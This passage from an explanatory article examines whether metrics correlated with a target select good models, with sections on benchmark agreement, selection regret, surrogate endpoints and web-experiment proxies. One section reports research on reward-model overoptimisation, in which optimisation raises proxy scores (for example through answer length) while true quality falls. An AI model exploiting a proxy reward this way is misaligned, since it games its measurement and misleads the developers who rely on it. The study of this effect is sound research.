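Agreement rose after fine-tuning for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. On average, two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from differences in the models' preparation, including their familiarity with the answer format, rather than in their underlying ability.

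These rankings are useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune the chosen model anyway, but less useful for deciding what a benchmark measures. After fine-tuning, benchmarks from different categories often agreed nearly as closely as benchmarks from the same category, so there is little evidence that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular. The first principal component also tracks pre-training compute. The pool includes a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, even smaller Pythia models, and models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the benchmarks may agree mostly because they all rank models by scale.

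The method would also work poorly for many safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning every model to refuse harmful requests would remove the differences in behaviour that a refusal benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Two cases out of 33

A coefficient can depend on a few test cases as well as on the models. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) asked language models to forecast how changes such as a new staff roster or an AI voice agent would affect simulated bank call centres. It then compared the models' ranking on these forecasts with their ranking on forecasts of 33 real changes at organisations, disguised so that the models wouldn't recognise them. Over 12 models, the two rankings had a ρ of 0.92. Without the two changes at a US bank, ρ fell to 0.73.

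The sum of squared rank differences more than tripled, from about 23 to about 77. Noise could explain much of this. The models in fourth to eighth place scored almost the same on the real changes, and reversing the order of five neighbours lowers a perfect ρ over 12 models by 0.14. But the benchmark may also predict best for organisations that resemble the ones it simulates. The two cases are the ones most like the simulation, which is about bank call centres and which Siddiqui and Perera had validated using records from this same US bank. The other 31 come from software teams, government call centres and workplace trials.

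Siddiqui and Perera obtained a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92 by resampling the real changes. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the benchmark scores or which 12 models they tested. The Fisher interval, which treats the models as the sample, runs from 0.67 to 0.98. Resampling models, real changes and simulated banks together would probably give a wider interval than either.

Removing any single model left ρ at 0.90 or higher, so no one model was responsible for the agreement. The agreement may have a common cause, since both scores reward forecasters for stating their uncertainty accurately, and the models' accuracy in this respect correlated at 0.78 between the two settings.

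### Building a pool that separates the causes

Statistical corrections work badly if nearly all the large models in a pool have a property and nearly all the small ones lack it. Researchers can instead change the pool by training models with and without the property at every size.

Suppose a developer takes a large, a medium and a small model, and trains two versions of each: one to refuse harmful requests, and one on the same amount of unrelated text. Benchmark P places all three refusing versions above the other three, and orders each group by size. Benchmark Q orders the models by size, and places the refusing version first within each size. With ties handled as usual, the coefficients are:

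| | ρ with size | ρ with trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark P | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Benchmark Q | 0.96 | 0.29 |

P follows refusal and Q follows size. With three refusing and three non-refusing models, 0.88 is the highest possible correlation with refusal. If the pool had contained only the refusing versions of the two larger models and the non-refusing version of the small one, P and Q would have ranked them identically.

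When a developer builds the pool by training models to differ in a property, the coefficients depend on how many models of each kind it trained, so they don't estimate ρ among released models. Training can also produce a cruder version of the property than the one that matters. A benchmark might easily detect a model trained to make openly racist remarks but miss the subtler bias of a commercial chatbot. If refusal training also makes a model worse at other tasks, the models with and without that training differ in more than refusal, so the developer has to measure their general ability too.

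Sanyal and colleagues used a related design when they trained image classifiers with and without wrong labels. Kulkarni and colleagues' design was also similar, because they varied one training setting at a time. They found that larger batches raised the effective rank of the matrix that converts a model's final representation into word predictions. But loss fell and then rose as batches grew, so a higher effective rank didn't reliably mean a better model.

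Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a claim based on a single model family. Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training as the effective rank of this matrix collapses, and earlier researchers had attributed the decline to this collapse. They trained a model with the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia, except for the arrangement of one component. Its effective rank didn't collapse, and its performance didn't deteriorate. When they trained it on less text with smaller batches, its effective rank became much lower, but its performance still didn't deteriorate.

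## Does a metric that correlates with the target choose good models?

Even when noise and common causes don't affect a rank correlation, it describes how a metric orders a pool of models, and a developer usually keeps only one. A metric can order the pool well and still rank a mediocre model first. A metric that ranks a good model first now can also rank a poor one first later, once developers start training models to raise it. A rank-correlation matrix is direct evidence only about the ordering, so claims about the top-ranked model, or about models trained to score well, need other tests.

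### One mistake among ten models

Suppose a metric ranks ten models correctly except that it places the fourth-best one first. The three better models each drop a place, and the other six stay where they are. The squared rank differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 12)/990 = 0.93. The table gives two invented sets of target scores that fit this ranking.

| True rank | Rank by the metric | Target score, close at the top | Target score, spread out |
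|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90.0 | 90 |
| 2 | 3 | 89.8 | 84 |
| 3 | 4 | 89.7 | 78 |
| 4 | 1 | 89.5 | 71 |
| 5 | 5 | 85.0 | 69 |
| 6 | 6 | 82.0 | 66 |
| 7 | 7 | 80.0 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 77.0 | 61 |
| 9 | 9 | 73.0 | 58 |
| 10 | 10 | 70.0 | 55 |

Selection regret is the gap in target score between the best model and the metric's first choice. It is 0.5 points in the close pool and 19 points in the spread-out one, although ρ is the same in both. The models in the spread-out pool average 69.6, so the metric's first choice is only 1.4 points better than a random pick would be on average. Among the top four models alone, ρ is −0.2, an extreme case of range restriction.

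The same ρ can also come with zero regret. If the metric's only mistake were to place the worst model seventh, ρ would again be 0.93, but the best model would still come first. Regret would be zero even if the metric ranked the best model first and reversed the order of the other nine, which gives a ρ of −0.45.

A developer who can measure the target for a few models needs a good shortlist more than a good first choice. In the example, the metric's top two include the best model, so measuring the target for both would remove the regret. Top-k overlap is the share of the k best models that are also among the metric's top k. In the example, it is 0 for k = 1, two thirds for k = 3 and 1 for k = 4. A random ranking of n models gives k/n on average, so an overlap of one half is no better than chance for the top five of ten models, but ten times chance for the top five of a hundred. The label-free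 metric MaNo, despite its low ρ on ImageNet-A, had an overlap of 0.82 for k = 11, where chance would give about 0.1.

Overlap doesn't measure how much better the missed models were, and neither does the number of wins that Locatello and colleagues counted in their transfer test. Regret accounts for this, but it depends on only two models, so it varies a lot from pool to pool.

### Regret and correlation in causal-effect estimation

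Machlanski and colleagues measured both regret and correlation for metrics used to select models of treatment effects. They used ten versions of each of four benchmark datasets, where researchers know the effects or can check them against a randomised trial. The candidate models combined seven estimation methods with nine kinds of learner and a grid of hyperparameter settings. The researchers scored each candidate on the validation metrics by ten-fold cross-validation. They then retrained every candidate, including those that a developer would have rejected, on all the training data and measured its true error on test data.

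Two of their targets are the error in the average effect and the error in the effects on individuals. One family of metrics, called matching, uses a substitute for the missing outcome. It finds the most similar person who had the other treatment and treats the difference between the two people's outcomes as the true effect. One version compares a candidate's average effect with the average of these substitutes, and another compares them person by person. These are the results for IHDP, a dataset about the effect of specialised childcare on infants' later cognitive test scores:

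| Matching compares | Correlation with average-effect error | Average-effect error of the selected models | Correlation with individual-effect error | Individual-effect error of the selected models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.954 | 0.323 | 0.599 | 3.199 |
| Person by person | 0.629 | 0.164 | 0.895 | 0.718 |
| Best available candidate | | 0.000 | | 0.585 |

For individual effects, comparing person by person gave both a higher correlation and selected models with lower error. For the average effect, comparing averages gave a much higher correlation but selected models with about twice the error of comparing person by person. The two errors have standard errors of 0.098 and 0.067, so this difference could be due to chance, and with three matched people instead of one, comparing averages led to an error of only 0.176. Still, the extra 0.3 of correlation didn't lead to a visibly better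 choice of model.

One possible reason is that the substitute is slightly wrong. Suppose the true average effect is 4.0 and matching estimates 4.3. A candidate that estimates 10 ranks far below one that estimates 5 whichever number is used, so the correlation stays high. But the top-ranked candidate will be one that estimates 4.3, because a large pool almost always contains a candidate with the same error as matching. The size of the pool also explains the best available error of 0.000. Some candidate will estimate the average effect exactly by luck, and no metric could identify it in advance, so part of the regret is unavoidable.

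On News, a dataset about how the device someone reads an article on affects their experience, two metrics with the same correlation selected models with very different errors. Person-by-person matching correlated at 0.315 with individual-effect error, and the models it selected had an average error of 1.738. A metric that takes its substitute effects from a second trained model also correlated at 0.315, but the models it selected had an error of 4.426. A third metric correlated at only 0.229 after aligning its sign, yet the models it selected had an error of 1.616, close to the best available 1.540.

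However, these coefficients may not be rank correlations. Machlanski and colleagues call them that, but their formula correlates the scores and errors themselves. On the Jobs dataset, nine different metrics have the same coefficient with average-effect error, 0.530, which would be very unlikely if the coefficients were computed from ranks. A few candidates with enormous errors could explain the match, because every metric that detects them would get about the same coefficient, however it orders the rest. Some of the disagreement with regret may therefore come from outliers, which are the reason Yu and colleagues preferred Spearman's ρ.

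Machlanski and colleagues recommend using both regret and correlation. They prioritize regret when a developer wants a single model, and see correlation as useful for choosing several models to average or for checking that the top model didn't rank first by chance. They also found that the choice of validation metric affected the final error more than the choice of estimation method did.

### Selecting on error

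The top-ranked model usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the metric overstates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the metric equals the target plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise averages zero, then

expected target = average + (metric − average) × V_target / (V_target + V_noise),

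where V stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, a model that scores 10 points above average on the metric is on average only 5 points above average on the target.

Regret grows with the size of the pool even if the correlation stays the same. Suppose the metric and the target correlate at 0.9 and the target has a standard deviation of 5 points. Average regret is then 0.8 points when choosing among ten models, 1.3 among 100 and 1.6 among 1,000. The selected model still gets better as the pool grows, but more slowly than the best available one.

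Rare, large errors make selection worse. Suppose a metric ranks 1,000 models perfectly, except that ten models of random quality saw the benchmark's answers during training and take the top ten places. ρ is still about 0.98, but the top-ranked model is on average no better than one picked at random. A pool of ten drawn from these models would most likely include none that saw the answers, and the metric would then rank them perfectly.

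### Training against a proxy

Unlike selection, training can produce models that differ from all those in the pool used to compute the coefficient. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this effect for reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train chatbots to score highly on these models.

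Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of which they used to train smaller reward models, called proxies. The proxy score is the metric here, and the gold score is the target.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways: reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling therefore selects answers instead of models. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

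To describe the curves, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The change in gold score was

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling;
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for n up to 60,000. More training pairs generally led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance.

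Independent normal noise can't explain why the gold score falls, because with such noise the expected target always rises with the metric. Either the noise had a different distribution, or optimisation raised the proxy score in ways that didn't improve the answers. Length is a plausible example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the target. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

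The ρ between proxy and gold scores would be close to +1 over the checkpoints before the peak and close to −1 over those after it. The early coefficient does not predict this change.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much optimisation a proxy can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

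√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. This law fitted their results with an R² of 97% to 99%. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only about 25%. Doubling the comparisons supports an increase in K of only about 0.7. If K grows faster than that, the extra optimisation may reduce the gold score. Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model of choosing among normally distributed values by noisy comparisons, which resembles choosing from a large pool of models by a noisy metric.

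### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers faced a similar problem much earlier. A trial that waits for deaths can take years, so they would like to use a surrogate endpoint instead, meaning a marker such as blood pressure that can be measured sooner. A marker that predicts the outcome among patients may still be a bad surrogate.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs did suppress them. But among patients taking either of two of the drugs, 63 of 755 died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. This pattern, in which a marker correlates with the outcome and the treatment improves the marker but worsens the outcome, is called the surrogate paradox. It can happen if the marker and the outcome share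 a cause that the treatment doesn't affect, such as damaged heart muscle, or if the treatment also does harm that the marker doesn't reflect.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for surrogates. Among patients with the same marker value, the treatment they received should give no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker).

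The marker must also predict the outcome. If the condition holds, a treatment that leaves the marker's distribution unchanged also leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged, so a test for an effect on the marker can replace a test for an effect on the outcome. The condition did not hold for the heart drugs, since patients who took them died more often despite having fewer irregular heartbeats.

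For model metrics, a change in training is the equivalent of a treatment. Suppose models that score 80% on a benchmark average 70% on the target after ordinary training, but only 60% if developers also fine-tuned them on practice questions. The benchmark then fails Prentice's criterion for this kind of fine-tuning, though it may pass for other changes, such as longer training. The criterion is hard to confirm, because a researcher who finds no difference may have tested too few models.

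### Do changes in the metric predict changes in the target?

Medical statisticians also use a stronger test that requires many trials. They estimate each treatment's effect on the marker and on the outcome, then check how well the first predicts the second across trials. In 2000, Buyse and colleagues distinguished this trial-level association from the individual-level association between marker and outcome among patients.

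In machine learning, a trial would compare models that received a training change with otherwise identical models that didn't. In this invented example, a developer applies a different change to each of four models:

| Starting model | Metric, before and after | Target, before and after | Change in metric | Change in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50, 54 | 40, 39 | +4 | −1 |
| Medium | 60, 63 | 50, 51 | +3 | +1 |
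| Large | 70, 72 | 60, 62 | +2 | +2 |
| Very large | 80, 81 | 70, 73 | +1 | +3 |

Across all eight models, ρ between the metric and the target is 0.98, mainly because larger models do better on both. Across the four training changes, ρ is −1. The metric is therefore good for choosing among the eight models but bad for deciding which training change to adopt. In a real study, the researcher should apply every change to several starting models, because in this example the kind of change varies with model size.

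A change in score is harder to measure than the score itself. On a 200-question test with about 70% of answers correct, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points if their errors are independent. That is larger than any change in the table. Testing both versions on the same questions usually reduces the error, but detecting small effects still requires large tests or many trials.

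### Choosing proxies for online experiments

Companies that test changes to their websites run enough randomised trials to attempt this. They care about slow outcomes such as long-term profit, but usually have to decide using a faster proxy metric. A proxy can mislead them in the same way as a medical marker. For example, customers who click more may also buy more, but click-bait raises clicks and lowers purchases.

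Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, examined 69 candidate proxies for profit across 262 experiments on one consumer platform. Profit was measured during each experiment and the following four weeks. The usual procedure is to estimate each experiment's effects on a proxy and on profit, correlate the two across experiments, and rank the proxies by their correlations. This ranks metrics instead of models, but a company faces the same question of whether a good overall order leads to a good choice.

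The errors in the two estimates are related because both come from the same customers. If one group happens to have keener shoppers, its clicks and profit may both look higher even though the website change did nothing. The observed covariance is therefore the covariance of the true effects plus the covariance of the errors. Statisticians have ways to subtract the covariance of the errors, which Provenzano calls shared error.

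Subtracting the shared error from the observed covariances can make the ranking worse. In Provenzano's worked example, proxies A and B have true covariances with profit of 1.0 and 0.8, and shared errors of 1.0 and 0.4, so their observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the shared errors shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2, but the uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same. Ranking A ahead of B with the same reliability would then take 16 times as many experiments.

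The example only works because the better proxy has the larger shared error. To check this in the real data, Provenzano split each experiment's customers in half and measured the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on profit in the other, which makes the errors independent. Across the proxies, the agreement between these effects correlated with the shared error (ρ = 0.65).

A simulation based on the same data then compared ways of ranking the proxies. In the table, pair accuracy is the share of proxy pairs ranked in the right order, which is Kendall's τ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Top-5 regret is how much higher the average true correlation with profit is for the best five proxies than for the five selected.

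| Ranking method | Pair accuracy | Top-5 overlap | Top-5 regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects only for noise in the proxy | 0.853 | 0.523 | 0.041 |
| No correction | 0.819 | 0.667 | 0.012 |
| Random-effects model | 0.721 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
| Removes the shared error completely | 0.648 | 0.211 | 0.133 |

The method with the best overall order has more than three times the top-5 regret of the uncorrected method, which makes most of its mistakes in the middle of the ranking, where they don't affect a shortlist. The random-effects model estimates the true correlations almost without bias, yet it finds only about a third of the best five. Separate random errors for each proxy change the proxies' order, unlike a bias that they all share.

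The real experiments gave weaker support. Provenzano ranked the proxies on half of the experiments, then used the other half to calculate the profit per adopted change from using each proxy to choose changes. Over 67 random splits, the average ρ between the rankings and the profits was 0.249 without correction and 0.124 after removing the shared error completely. Ranking the proxies by the shared error alone gave about 0.305. None of the differences from the uncorrected method was statistically significant.

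A simple association among customers therefore did at least as well as the trial-level test, probably because the trial-level evidence was so noisy. Only about a tenth of the variance in the measured profit effects came from true differences between experiments. A few experiments also dominated the correlations, so for a typical proxy the 262 experiments were equivalent to only about ten equally influential ones. In the simulations, removing the shared error did improve the ranking when the outcome was much more reliable and there were enough experiments. It should also help on a platform where many changes resemble click-bait, because the association among customers would then point to the wrong proxies.

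The study also shows how easily a researcher can overrate a proxy. When Provenzano used the same customers both to decide whether to adopt a change and to measure its profit, the uncorrected method's ρ rose from 0.249 to 0.562. A researcher can similarly inflate the correlation between changes in a benchmark score and changes in a target by computing both from the same test questions.
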